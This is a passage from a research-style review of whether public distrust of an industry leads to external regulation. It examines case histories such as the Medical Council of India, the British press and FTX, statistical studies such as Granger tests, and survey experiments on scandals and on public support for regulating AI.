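Indian politicians named distrust as a reason for reform more plainly than politicians in any of the other cases. The Medical Council of India was responsible for registering and disciplining doctors and overseeing medical schools. In March 2016 a parliamentary committee reported that the council had repeatedly failed in all its duties and that "distrust replaced the high status the doctor once enjoyed in society". Two months later the Supreme Court used rare constitutional powers to appoint a committee to oversee reform (Kane and Calnan, 2016, *Erosion of Trust in the Medical Profession in India*). Parliament voted to abolish the council in 2019. A new commission took over in 2020, and the government appoints its leading members.

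The case seems to support the claim that distrust leads to regulation, but Kane and Calnan note that no large survey in India had measured trust in doctors. They cite smaller studies suggesting that patients may still trust the doctors they know, and argue that the council's failures had damaged trust in medical institutions more than trust in individual doctors.

The process had also begun well before the committee's report. In 2010, after police arrested the council's president on a bribery charge, the government dissolved the council for three years. In 2011 ministers introduced a bill to create a new regulator, but the bill made no progress. The council controlled the opening of medical schools, so corruption there was reason enough to replace it, even if patients had never heard of the council. The committee may have mentioned distrust because it saw distrust as a problem in itself,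 or because distrust helped it argue for something it already wanted.

### Britain's least trusted occupations

A less biased way to find negative cases is to take the least trusted groups in a poll and check who regulates them. Apart from politicians, the groups that the fewest people trusted to tell the truth in the 2025 Ipsos survey were social media influencers (6%), advertising executives (16%), journalists (26%), business leaders (31%) and estate agents (32%). None of them needs a licence to work. By contrast, official bodies can ban nurses (92%), doctors (85%) and teachers (82%) from their professions.

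In Britain, then, strict external regulation tends to go with high trust. Regulation may have helped create that trust, or people may trust these professions for other reasons and want strict rules because professional mistakes can be so harmful. Either way, low trust in the other groups has not been enough to bring them under similar control.

**The press.** Only 19% of people trusted journalists when Ipsos first asked about them in 1983. Ten years later an official review recommended a tribunal with legal powers to deal with complaints against newspapers, but ministers did not create one. In July 2011, The Guardian reported that the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The prime minister set up a public inquiry under a judge, Brian Leveson.

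Leveson's report of November 2012 recommended that newspapers set up a new, independent self-regulator, with a law to ensure that an outside body checked its standards. Politicians created that body by royal charter in 2013. Parliament also passed a rule that could have made newspapers outside an approved regulator pay both sides' costs in court cases, but ministers never brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Most national newspapers joined an industry-funded regulator that has never applied for approval. The Independent's leading article was therefore wrong about newspapers themselves when it said that self-regulation survives only with public confidence.

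Newspapers had unusual protection against regulation. Politicians depend on them for favourable coverage, and many people object on principle to state control of the press. In Aghion and colleagues' model, people prefer regulation by even corrupt officials to leaving a harmful industry unregulated. But newspapers are supposed to expose corrupt officials, so giving those officials power over the press could do more harm than leaving the press unregulated. The public also did not trust politicians more than journalists. In 1983, 18% trusted politicians to tell the truth, and by 2025 9% did.

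Commercial television channels have had a legal duty to report the news impartially since the 1950s, while Parliament left newspapers to regulate themselves. Yet television news was the more trusted of the two. In 1983, 63% of people trusted television newsreaders, more than three times as many as trusted journalists.

Estate agents have come under some external regulation, though much less than doctors. A 1979 law lets officials ban agents who are unfit to practise, and since 2008 agents who sell homes have had to belong to a scheme that handles complaints. In 2019 a working group appointed by ministers recommended licences and compulsory qualifications. In October 2025 the government was still consulting on qualifications.

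No single scandal has drawn national attention to estate agents, so their case fits the theory that regulation requires a crisis. The distrust may also be shallow. *Trust in estate agents increasing, new research shows* (Property Industry Eye, 2026) reports a survey for the property company iamproperty in which 51% of consumers trusted their own agent. The question differs from Ipsos's, but people may complain about estate agents in general without being angry enough to demand a law.

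Journalists and estate agents show only that a group can remain distrusted for years without strict regulation. The clergy are a better test of what happens after trust falls, because trust in them dropped from 85% in 1983 to 55% in 2025, the largest decline reported in the Ipsos polls. Child abuse scandals in several churches added to the pressure for reform, but in 2025 the Church of England still disciplined its clergy through its own tribunals.

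### FTX and Exxon

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, used customers' money to trade through another of his companies. The losses were huge, one person was clearly to blame, and senators had already introduced a regulatory bill that August. But Bankman-Fried had supported the bill, which became an embarrassment, and it stalled.

Republicans and Democrats agreed that Bankman-Fried was guilty of fraud, but in a survey soon after FTX's collapse, 31% of Democrats and only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Prospect reports that the gap was wider among people who first heard the news from media on their own side, with 42% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans blaming a lack of regulation. Even most of those Democrats did not blame weak regulation, so the scandal never became a clear argument for new rules.

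In 2025 Congress did pass a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars. Cryptocurrency companies had lobbied for it, which fits Stigler's theory better than the idea that distrust leads to regulation. The EU adopted broader rules in 2023, but its negotiators had agreed on them five months before FTX collapsed.

Americans had disliked the oil and gas industry for years before the Exxon scandal of 2015. In August 2001, 24% viewed it positively and 54% negatively, according to Newport and Carroll. In September 2015, the website Inside Climate News revealed that Exxon's scientists had produced accurate models of global warming since the late 1970s, while the company emphasised the uncertainty in public. Culpepper and Lee write that the scandal had no visible effect on American climate policy.

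Party loyalty seems to have blocked new regulation of oil companies' effect on the climate, though the companies already faced many rules on pollution and safety. Culpepper told Grossmann that in a survey years later, reading about the scandal made Democrats want stricter climate rules but did not change Republicans' views, and it did not make either group care more about the issue. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2015, so anger among Democrats could not have produced a law.

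### The cases compared

The trust figures below come from different questions, so they are not comparable between rows.

| Case | Trust before the event | Focusing event | Bill already existed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug makers | No polls | Poisonous medicine, autumn 1937 | Yes, since 1933 | Strict law in 1938 |
| US auditors | 41% rated their ethics highly (November 2001) | Enron, late 2001; WorldCom, June 2002 | Not before Enron; yes before WorldCom | End of self-regulation in 2002 |
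| US banks | 22% had confidence (2009) | Goldman Sachs hearing, April 2010 | Yes, since 2009 | Strict law in 2010, partly loosened in 2018 |
| Technology companies in the EU | No yearly poll | Snowden leaks, June 2013 | Yes, since 2012 | Strict law, adopted in 2016 |
| Technology companies in the US | No yearly poll | Snowden leaks, June 2013 | No | No general federal privacy law |
| Medical Council of India | No large survey | Bribery arrest, 2010; critical report, 2016 | Not in 2010; a failed bill by 2016 | New regulator in 2020 |
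| British press | 19% trusted journalists (1983) | Phone hacking, July 2011 | No | Self-regulation continued |
| British estate agents | 32% trusted them (2025) | None | Proposal for licences in 2019 | Some rules, but no licences |
| British clergy | 85% trusted them (1983) | Abuse scandals over many years | No | Church of England kept its own tribunals |
| US cryptocurrency companies | No yearly poll | Collapse of FTX, November 2022 | Yes, since August 2022 | Bill stalled; law the industry wanted in 2025 |
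| Exxon | 24% had a positive view of oil and gas (2001) | Revelations about its research, September 2015 | No | No new federal climate law in response |

Distrust does not always lead to external regulation. Newspapers kept self-regulation despite decades of distrust and a national scandal, and the Church of England kept its tribunals although trust in the clergy had fallen by 30 points. Regulation may still follow, but for newspapers the delay would be more than 40 years.

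The table provides less evidence about whether distrust is necessary for regulation. None of the regulated industries is known to have kept the public's trust until the law passed, and trust in auditors and banks had clearly fallen. British doctors and television newsreaders are better evidence that regulation can come without distrust.

Whether a scandal or disaster leads to regulation seems to depend more on whether a bill already exists than on the level of public trust. WorldCom, the Goldman Sachs hearing, the 1937 drug deaths and, in Europe, the Snowden leaks all revived or strengthened an existing bill. Little followed where there was no bill, as with American privacy law, the British press and Exxon. FTX is an exception, and these cases were famous, not randomly chosen, so the pattern needs testing on a larger set. Earlier distrust may also have helped produce some of the bills. Tugwell,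 for example, knew the men who wrote *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* before he asked Roosevelt for a new drug law.

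## Statistical studies across countries and over time

Histories of famous laws leave out the many years and countries in which no such law passed, but statistical studies can include them. The largest such study found that corporate scandals tend to come before new financial rules, but it did not measure trust. Studies that did measure trust found that countries with less trusting populations have more rules, and that distrustful people want more of them. Most of this evidence compares countries at about the same time, so it cannot show whether the distrust or the rules came first.

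### The Granger test

For trust and regulation, a simple Granger test of whether one helps to forecast the other has two equations:

- rules this year = a + b × (rules last year) + c × (fall in trust last year) + error
- fall in trust this year = d + e × (fall in trust last year) + f × (rules last year) + error

A researcher fits both equations to the data. If c is clearly different from zero, falls in trust help predict rules beyond what past rules predict. If f is clearly different from zero, rules help predict falls in trust, and both can be true at once.

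The figures below describe an invented industry.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in trust (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| New rules | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In this example, past rules don't help predict new ones. Whether a year had four new rules or eight, the next year had four as often as eight. The best forecast from past rules alone is therefore six every year, which is always off by two. But there were always eight new rules the year after trust fell, and four the year after it held steady. With a = 4, b = 0 and c = 0.4, the first equation predicts years 2 to 9 exactly. In the second equation, f is zero because trust was as likely to fall after four new rules as after eight. Real data never fit this well, so researchers check whether adding trust improves the forecasts by more than chance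 would explain.

As with the lift inspectors, accidents could have caused both the distrust and the rules. Falling trust would then predict the rules without affecting them. Trust can also fall before a law passes because the industry damages its reputation by fighting the bill.

The test can also miss a real cause. If distrust takes six years to produce a law, a researcher who looks back only three years may find nothing.

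### Two centuries of scandals and rules

Hail and colleagues used this method to study corporate scandals and financial regulation in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They started with 12 countries known for accounting scandals and added 11 other large economies, then Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. They found events by reading earlier research and searching newspaper archives, and asked local experts to check the results. For much of the period they could not search Portuguese newspapers electronically, so they skimmed Friday editions or front pages at the National Library in Lisbon.

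Hail and colleagues counted an event as an accounting scandal only if it involved financial reporting, broke the law or local moral standards, harmed outsiders such as shareholders, and caused a public outcry. They put scandals in which financial reporting played little or no part, such as bribery and insider trading, in separate categories. At least two researchers classified each event. The final count was 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations.

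For each country and year, the study recorded whether there was at least one new scandal and whether there was at least one new regulation. It dated scandals from the first press reports and regulations from enactment. Its equations used the average of the previous three years and controlled for income per head, inflation and lasting differences between countries. Stricter versions also controlled for financial crises and for anything that affected every country in the same year.

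Scandals predicted regulation. A country had a 16% chance of a new regulation in a given year if it had no scandal in the previous three years, and a 22% chance if it had a scandal in each of those years. Regulation predicted scandals more strongly, with the chance of a new scandal rising from 21% to 35%.

The first of these links is not robust. In the table, a coefficient of 0.43 means that scandals in all three previous years raised the odds of new regulation by about half.

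| Version of the test | Effect of past scandals on regulation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All events, 1800–2015 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Also controlling for financial crises and worldwide changes each year | 0.30 | Only at the 10% level |
| Accounting scandals and accounting rules only | 0.08 | No |
| All events, 1800–1945 | 0.19 | No |
| All events, 1946–2015 | 0.53 | Yes |
| All events, 1970–2015 | 0.18 | No |

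The result for accounting alone fits poorly with crisis theory, because if scandals over false accounts lead to any new rules, those should include accounting rules. The broader result may partly reflect scandals and rules of all kinds becoming more common in the same periods.

Scandals significantly predicted regulation only after 1946, and the link disappears when the data start in 1970. Hail and colleagues suggest that governments felt less public pressure before 1946, when few of them were democratic. But the estimates for the periods before and after 1946 differ by only about one standard error, so the link may not have strengthened. After 1970, scandals were so frequent that there were few years without one to use as a comparison. Britain had only six such years, and Japan had eight.

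Scandals predicted regulation in 14 of the 26 countries, most strongly in Israel, Greece, South Korea and India. The United States was not one of the 14, although the law that followed Enron and WorldCom is a standard example of a scandal leading to regulation. These tests had no controls, and when Hail and colleagues added income and inflation, the link remained significant only in Greece, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. With 26 tests at the 10% level, chance would produce two or three significant results, though in about half of those, scandals would predict less regulation.

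Regulation predicted later scandals in 15 countries. Companies may have moved their misconduct to areas that the new rules did not cover, or the rules may have made existing misconduct easier to punish. For example, American companies could treat bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business until a 1977 law made such bribery an offence, and the SEC brought more than 50 cases under that law in the next 20 years. Hail and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. They also could not tell why regulation follows scandals, since a regulator who wanted to fix the problem, one who only wanted to look busy, and a politician hostile to markets would all produce the same pattern.

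Hail and colleagues published the study as a registered report, which means the journal reviewed their research plan before anyone knew the results. Compared with most work of this kind, this left them less freedom to pick the version of the test that gave the most striking result.

The study's main limitation as evidence about trust is that it measures scandals rather than trust itself. Hail, Tahoun and Wang assume that intense newspaper coverage puts pressure on politicians and regulators to act, as they explain in *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals*, a summary for general readers. They had no polls to show whether the public lost trust between the coverage and the regulation. They also counted self-regulation as regulation where they could, including the founding of a professional institute for American accountants. Some of their 1,081 regulations are therefore examples of the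 self-regulation that distrust is supposed to end.

### Distrustful countries and distrustful people

Aghion and colleagues measured trust to test their model of why people who distrust business vote for regulation. They used the World Values Survey, whose interviewers asked people in many countries, in four waves between 1981 and 2003, whether "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". The researchers counted the second answer as distrust. Their main measure of regulation was the number of steps needed to open a business legally in 1999.

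| Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of people, and steps to open a business | 57 countries | Ten points more distrust goes with about 15% more steps |
| No confidence at all in major companies, and steps to open a business | 55 countries | Ten points more goes with about 16% more steps |
| Distrust of people, and rigid employment law | 57 countries | More distrust goes with more rigid law, but significant only at the 10% level |
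| Distrust of people, and belief that competition is harmful | 73,607 people | 0.10 higher on a ten-point scale |
| Distrust of companies, and belief that competition is harmful | 60,611 people | 0.39 higher on a ten-point scale |
| Distrust of foreign companies, and preference for a planned economy | 7,982 people in former communist countries | 7.8 points more likely to prefer one |

The comparisons between countries controlled for income, education and population, but they do not show whether distrust led to the rules or living under the rules made people distrustful. The dates of the data do not show which came first either, because the trust figures are averages that include surveys from after 1999. The link also disappears when only poor countries are compared. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to former communist countries, where distrust was high but regulation was light,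 and argue that these countries had not yet settled into a stable state.

The results for individuals are better evidence that distrust leads to regulation. They compare people in the same country, so differences in national rules cannot explain why some want more government control than others. But they concern only the demand for rules, and most of the effects are small. Distrust of companies had about four times as large an effect on views of competition as distrust of people in general. This suggests that trust in the group facing regulation matters more, although the questions also differ in other ways.

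Aghion and colleagues looked at support for government control of wages to link demand for regulation to actual rules. About 92% of Russians and 60% of the French favoured it, compared with less than half of people in the English-speaking and Nordic countries. Countries with more support tended to have more rigid employment law. That could mean that governments give people the rules they want, or that people come to approve of the rules they grew up with.

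The end of communism provides evidence on the opposite direction, whether changes in regulation affect trust. Communist governments had banned nearly all private business, and their successors allowed it within a few years, so the change in regulation came first. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people with little or no confidence in civil servants rose 12.5 percentage points more in formerly communist countries than in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The share who thought that taking a bribe could be justified rose 7.7 points more. Distrust of other people and of companies also rose more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

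Many things besides regulation changed after communism. Economic output fell everywhere at first, and new political systems replaced the old ones. Aghion and colleagues argue that nostalgia or hardship should have affected older people most, but distrust of others rose more among the young. They also found that the main changes in attitudes remained when they allowed for unemployment, economic growth and inequality.

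In these countries, opposition to competition and private ownership grew more than in the OECD, although distrust of other people rose only slightly more. People can evidently come to want more government control without first becoming much more distrustful.

### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation that researchers use to isolate a cause. It must change the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause.

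Simply comparing countries could mislead a researcher who wants to know whether business regulation reduces pollution, because dishonest business owners might both pollute more and provoke more rules. Suppose, however, that large countries have more rules for a reason unrelated to honesty. In this invented example, large countries require 12 steps to open a business and have 20 units of pollution, while small countries require eight steps and have 22 units. If size affects pollution only through the rules, the four extra steps reduced pollution by two units, or half a unit per step.

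Aghion and colleagues considered and rejected this method. A country's legal tradition affects how much it regulates, for example, but the colonists who brought French or English law may also have brought French or English attitudes to trust.

Pinotti (2012), in *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures*, used an instrumental variable to study a different question, whether regulation fails. Countries with more regulation have more pollution and larger shadow economies, which some economists take as proof that it does. Pinotti argued that the harm leads to the rules, because people who expect businesses to do harm demand more regulation. After controlling for trust, Pinotti no longer found that more regulation went with worse results.

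*Trust and Regulation* (Pinotti, 2009), an earlier version of this research, compares water pollution with the number of steps required to open a business. Countries requiring more steps had slightly more pollution, but after Pinotti controlled for trust, more steps were associated with significantly less pollution. He also used population as an instrument for the number of steps, because larger countries can spread the fixed costs of creating a regulator over more people, and population was unrelated to trust in the countries studied. This gave a larger estimated reduction in pollution, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

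Population is not a very convincing instrument for regulation. Pinotti acknowledged that it predicted regulation only weakly, and a weak instrument produces unreliable estimates. Population may also affect pollution other than through regulation, for example if large countries have more heavy industry.

This instrument isolates changes in regulation, not in trust, so even a perfect version would not show whether distrust causes regulation. Testing that claim would require something that affected lawmakers only by changing trust in an industry. A scandal does not qualify, because lawmakers also react to it directly. Pinotti found that countries with one point more trust required about 2% fewer steps to open a business, but accepted that heavy regulation might reduce trust.

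Pinotti's evidence on individuals is stronger. It covers 37,222 people in 32 mostly European countries, who rated on a ten-point scale whether firms should have more freedom or be controlled more effectively. Among people in the same country, the odds of favouring more control were about 15% lower for those who thought most people could be trusted. Allowing for age, gender, income and education reduced the difference to about 12%. Trust affected the views of ordinary people but not of insiders, a group that included politicians and senior officials. If that is right, a general loss of trust could influence lawmakers only through their voters, because it would not change what lawmakers themselves want.

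Williamson, Cline and Xiong later argued similarly that lack of trust is the main source of market inefficiency, which economists often blame on regulation. Their study also covers the results of regulation more than its origins.

### Trust and rules in the United States since the 1970s

Calcagno and Jackson ran Granger tests on yearly American data from the early 1970s to 2017 in *Social Trust and Regulation*, published in *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021), a book of proposals for regulatory reform. They objected that earlier researchers had relied on comparing countries, which differ in many ways that are hard to control for.

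The study measured trust as the share of people in the General Social Survey who say that most people can be trusted. That share fell from just over 45% in 1972 to just over 30% in 2018. To measure regulation, the study used a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in government rules and estimates which industries the rules affect. It controlled for economic growth, unemployment, inequality and confidence in several institutions.

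| Rules for | Did falling trust predict more rules? | Did more rules predict a change in trust? |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | No | Yes, lower trust |
| Health care | No | Yes, lower trust |
| Finance | Yes | Yes, lower trust |
| Mining | Yes | Yes, higher trust |

Overall, Calcagno and Jackson found stronger evidence that regulation predicts trust than that trust predicts regulation. They recommended reducing regulation, especially of finance, partly to raise trust, but this treats a prediction as a cause. Rules for finance increased sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, and the crisis could also have made people less trusting. The opposite result for mining also casts doubt on a causal link, since there is no obvious reason why mine safety rules should make Americans trust one another more.

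Calcagno and Jackson also had to estimate 19 of the 46 yearly trust figures, because the survey did not run every year. They usually averaged the years on either side, but a Granger test is supposed to use only information from the past. The 1995 figure, for example, is partly based on the 1996 survey, so a forecast of the rules made in 1996 would already include information from that year.

The larger problem is that the survey question is about people in general, and someone can trust their neighbours but distrust banks. Calcagno and Jackson cite research by Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba, who found that the effect of general trust on support for government intervention depends on people's confidence in the state relative to companies. A general decline in trust can reduce confidence in both, so it may leave that comparison unchanged.

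### The missing study

No published study seems to have tracked public trust in many industries alongside the rules for each one. Calcagno and Jackson had some of the necessary data, including yearly figures on health care and finance rules, and survey results on confidence in the leaders of medicine and finance. But they used the confidence data as controls and did not report whether confidence in medicine predicted health care rules.

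A study of this kind would need a poll with the same questions about the same industries every year. Gallup's question about 24 industries, which recorded the damage to accounting's reputation in 2002, is a suitable model. Twenty-five years of answers would provide 600 observations, compared with 44 in the American study. The poll would have to include industries that never faced new rules, to avoid the selection problem in histories of famous laws.

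To measure the rules, researchers would have to read them and record who controls enforcement. Word counts would not be enough, because a law can use "must" many times and still leave an industry in charge of its own discipline, while one sentence can abolish a professional council. Researchers would also need the date of each proposal, because Hail and colleagues' enactment dates may come years after a government decided to act.

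The study would also need a record of scandals and news coverage for each industry, so that researchers could compare industries that had similar scandals but lost different amounts of trust. Comparing industries within the same year would remove the effect of the general decline in trust, which all of them share. The equations should include lags of at least ten years, since some of the reforms described earlier took that long. They should also allow for the threshold in Aghion and colleagues' model.

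If the industries that lost more trust then faced more external regulation, that would be the best statistical evidence yet that distrust is a cause of regulation. It would not be conclusive, since those industries might have lost more trust because their scandals were worse in ways the news coverage did not capture.

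## Survey experiments on scandals and support for regulation

Researchers cannot choose which countries have a scandal, so in survey experiments they randomly assign people to read an article about a scandal or about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start in their politics, knowledge and trust in the industry, so if those who read about the scandal want stricter rules than the other group, the article is the likely reason. Without random assignment, the reason might be that people who follow scandals in the news already disliked the industry.

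These experiments test only whether a scandal changes what the public wants. They do not include legislators, so they cannot show that a change in opinion leads to a law. They can also overstate how much news changes opinion across a country, because people outside an experiment choose which news to read. If an article raises support for regulation by 0.10 points among its readers but only a fifth of the country reads it, average support rises by 0.02 points.

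### Articles about bank scandals

For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. The survey recorded their politics and attitudes, including how much they trusted big banks. Of these, 17,474 returned for the experiment, and each read one of eight articles.

The researchers modelled the articles on real news reports. Five covered a scandal at a large bank in the reader's country, such as Wells Fargo's mistreatment of its American customers. One only described the scandal, and two added comments from a left-wing or a right-wing party. Another blamed regulatory capture, pointing to people who move between senior jobs in government and in banks, and the fifth told the story of a single victim. The control group read about the ordinary business of a company outside banking, such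 as the retailer Office Depot.

Participants then rated how far they agreed with six statements, including that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail and that the government should not regulate banks too heavily because credit would become scarcer. The researchers reversed the scores for statements against regulation and combined all six into a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support for stricter rules.

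All five scandal articles raised support, as the researchers had predicted in a plan they registered beforehand. The plain account and the one with left-wing comments each raised it by 0.10 points, the victim's story by 0.11, the article on capture by 0.12 and the one with right-wing comments by 0.13. The differences between the five could be due to chance. The effects equal 13% to 17% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An average rise of 0.11 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 readers moving up by one point and the rest not moving. An article praising the bank's chief executive had no significant effect.

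The scandals were real, so many people in the control group had probably already heard of them, which would make the measured effects too small. On the other hand, people answered the questions right after reading the article, which could make the measured effects larger than the lasting ones.

Between August and October 2020, Culpepper, Jung and Lee repeated the test with new scandals at different banks, including RBS in Britain and Goldman Sachs in the United States. They used only articles that blamed regulatory capture, because that type had worked most consistently the first time. The new articles raised support by 0.06 points across the six countries, half as much as the first ones on capture. The effect was statistically significant, but the drop suggests that its size depends a good deal on the scandal.

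### Countries where the articles made no difference

The results for individual countries were less consistent. The table shows them next to each country's average trust in big banks, which people had rated from 1 (no trust) to 9 (a lot of trust).

| Country | Average trust in big banks | Significant effect in the first experiment? | Significant effect in the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4.00 | No | No |
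| Australia | 3.58 | Yes | Yes (0.09) |
| United States | 3.26 | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | 3.05 | No | Yes (0.10) |
| France | 3.01 | Yes | Yes (0.10) |
| Germany | 2.91 | Yes | No |

Culpepper, Jung and Lee think the articles failed in Switzerland because banks are so important to its economy and so close to its politicians. The Swiss also trusted banks more. Their most common rating was 5, the middle of the scale, while in every other country it was 1, so there may have been less hidden hostility for an article to bring out.

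If trust explained the results, however, the articles should also have had a weaker effect in Australia, which had the second-highest trust, than in Germany, which had the lowest. But Australians responded in both experiments and Germans in only one. For the second experiment, the researchers blame the article they used in Germany and the heated American election campaign of September 2020. They had not predicted any differences between countries, and the weak Swiss and British results in the first experiment were not significantly different from the others, so chance alone may explain the variation.

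### Facebook, Goldman Sachs and Australia's banks

Experiments on technology companies have found larger effects. For *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2023. Some read about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data, and the control group read about an ordinary retailer. Everyone then rated four statements, including one that favoured more regulation even if it meant fewer inventions like the iPhone. Support rose in all four countries, with the smallest increase in the United Kingdom (0.10 points on a five-point scale) and the largest in the United States (0.32). People on the left and the right reacted about equally.

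Reading the scandal article also led people to rate the regulation of technology companies as more important to them personally, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Those who became more interested had trusted the government less to begin with, so distrust of government evidently does not stop people from taking an interest in regulation.

In the group that read about the scandal, the share of centrists and conservatives who strongly supported regulating technology companies rose from 36% in the first survey to 50% afterwards. Among progressives it rose from 53% to 63%. These before-and-after figures are less reliable than the comparison with the control group, because people may change their answers for reasons other than the scandal. Participants also read in the article that Facebook's parent company had escaped legal liability, which could have annoyed them by itself.

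In 2016, Culpepper and Lee ran an experiment about the Goldman Sachs hearing that preceded the Dodd-Frank Act. Some participants read an article that focused on the bank's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein. They felt more negative, blamed banks more for the financial crisis and wanted more regulation of markets than the control group did. This supports the idea that a scandal has more political force when it has a recognisable villain. But the Act was already six years old, so the experiment shows only how people respond to that kind of story.

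The Australian experiment was much less successful. In 2018 a public inquiry exposed banks that had charged customers for services they never received, including some that had charged customers who had died. Culpepper and Lee surveyed 1,200 Australians soon after the inquiry's last hearings (*Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*). The experiment used three articles about the scandal. The first described the victims and called for the big banks to be split up. The second criticised the regulator and called for jail sentences. The third contained shortened versions of both stories and blamed governments of both main parties for letting banks grow so powerful.

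All three articles made readers angrier, two of them by about a point on a five-point scale, and supporters of each party reacted the same way. But none significantly changed support for financial regulation in the sample as a whole. The only group whose support changed was people with no party affiliation who read the third article. About a quarter of the sample had no party affiliation, so this result rests on roughly 60 readers. Culpepper and Lee had mainly expected the third article to have the weakest effect, and they warn against generalising from one study.

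The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. With about 240 people in each group, an effect had to reach around 18% of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, and none of the five effects in *Banklash* was that large. Australian newspapers had also covered the inquiry for most of the year, so people may have learned little new from one more article.

### Anger or distrust

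None of these results shows that the articles worked by lowering trust. In *Banklash*, people whose trust in banks was one unit lower scored 0.16 points higher on support for regulation, a slightly larger difference than any of the articles produced. But the researchers did not assign trust at random. Someone who lost a job in the financial crisis might both distrust banks and want to punish them. Someone else might distrust banks because they think the rules are too weak.

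Suppose, though, that the whole link is causal and that one unit means one point on the nine-point trust scale. An article that raised support by 0.11 entirely through distrust would then have to lower trust by about 0.7 points, or by 1.4 points if only half the link is causal. The larger drop is more than the difference between Switzerland and Germany, which seems a lot for one article. *Banklash* uses only the trust people reported before reading. The researchers could have checked whether trust fell that much by asking about it again afterwards, as they apparently did in earlier trials. The University of Oxford's announcement of a talk on those trials, *How the Public Responds to Media Representations of Bankers*, lists trust in banks among the things measured after people had read the articles.

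The researchers instead expected the articles to increase support for regulation by making readers angry. Their project's official report, CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, states that anger accounted for part of the bank articles' effect. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler give more detail for the Facebook experiment, where they used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger went with 0.144 points more support for regulation. Multiplying the two gives about 0.23 points, more than 99% of the article's effect on support.

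That figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned the article but could not randomly assign anger. Readers who became angriest may be the kind of people who want more regulation anyway, for instance because they care a great deal about fairness. In that case, the effect attributed to anger would actually come from their character. In an appendix to the Australian study, Culpepper and Lee tested how much hidden influence of this kind would eliminate anger's apparent role. They found that a moderate amount would be enough, and they advise caution about their result.

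Anger and distrust are also hard to separate. A reader who learns that a company misused private data may become angry with it and stop trusting it at the same time. The Facebook analysis included anger but not trust in technology companies, so some of the apparent effect of anger may be due to distrust. An analysis that included only trust could overstate the effect of distrust for the same reason.

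Still, a scandal can probably increase demand for rules without a lasting loss of trust. People are angry about a particular event, while trust polls usually measure opinion of a whole group. This may be why trust in British doctors largely held up after Harold Shipman's conviction. If scandals increase demand for rules mainly through anger, trust polls may miss the change in opinion that matters to politicians, and that change may fade faster than distrust would.

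Distrust could instead act as built-up resentment that a scandal releases. Culpepper, Jung and Lee explain Switzerland this way, but the Facebook experiment suggests otherwise. The article raised support for regulation by 0.125 points among people who already felt very angry with technology companies, and by 0.316 points among those who had felt little anger. People who did not think the economy was rigged also reacted more strongly than those who did. This may be partly because angry people already supported strict rules and had less room to move up the scale. Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that a scandal does most damage to an industry that people already resent.

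### News about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly varied what people read about its dangers, rather than how much they trust the companies that develop it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about how much energy AI uses. Others read that AI could save energy, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked how likely people were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100.

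Support was already high in the control group, which averaged 42. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points, and by 7.6 when the text came from a scientist rather than a journalist. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, but this change was not statistically significant. Relative to the length of the scale, the negative text had about the same effect as an average scandal article in *Banklash*. The evidence is weaker, however, because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The overall result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance under the stricter two-sided test. The negative text described a harm but accused nobody of misconduct, so people can evidently want more regulation without a scandal.

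Information about AI may affect people's views for at least a few days. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which workers read expert comments on AI's likely effects on society. Days later, those who had read about risks such as racial bias were less willing to let governments use AI to make decisions. Whether the workers had a good or bad experience with a computer program as their boss made no difference. The experiment did not measure support for rules on AI developers.

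*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction did the least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. However, willingness to act is not the same as support for regulation.

One experiment asked people to choose between self-regulation and external regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features, including whether the government or technology companies would be in charge. Overall, they preferred government control, but only by about three percentage points. Their preference for safety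 over innovation was about four times as strong. Brazilians slightly preferred company control, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

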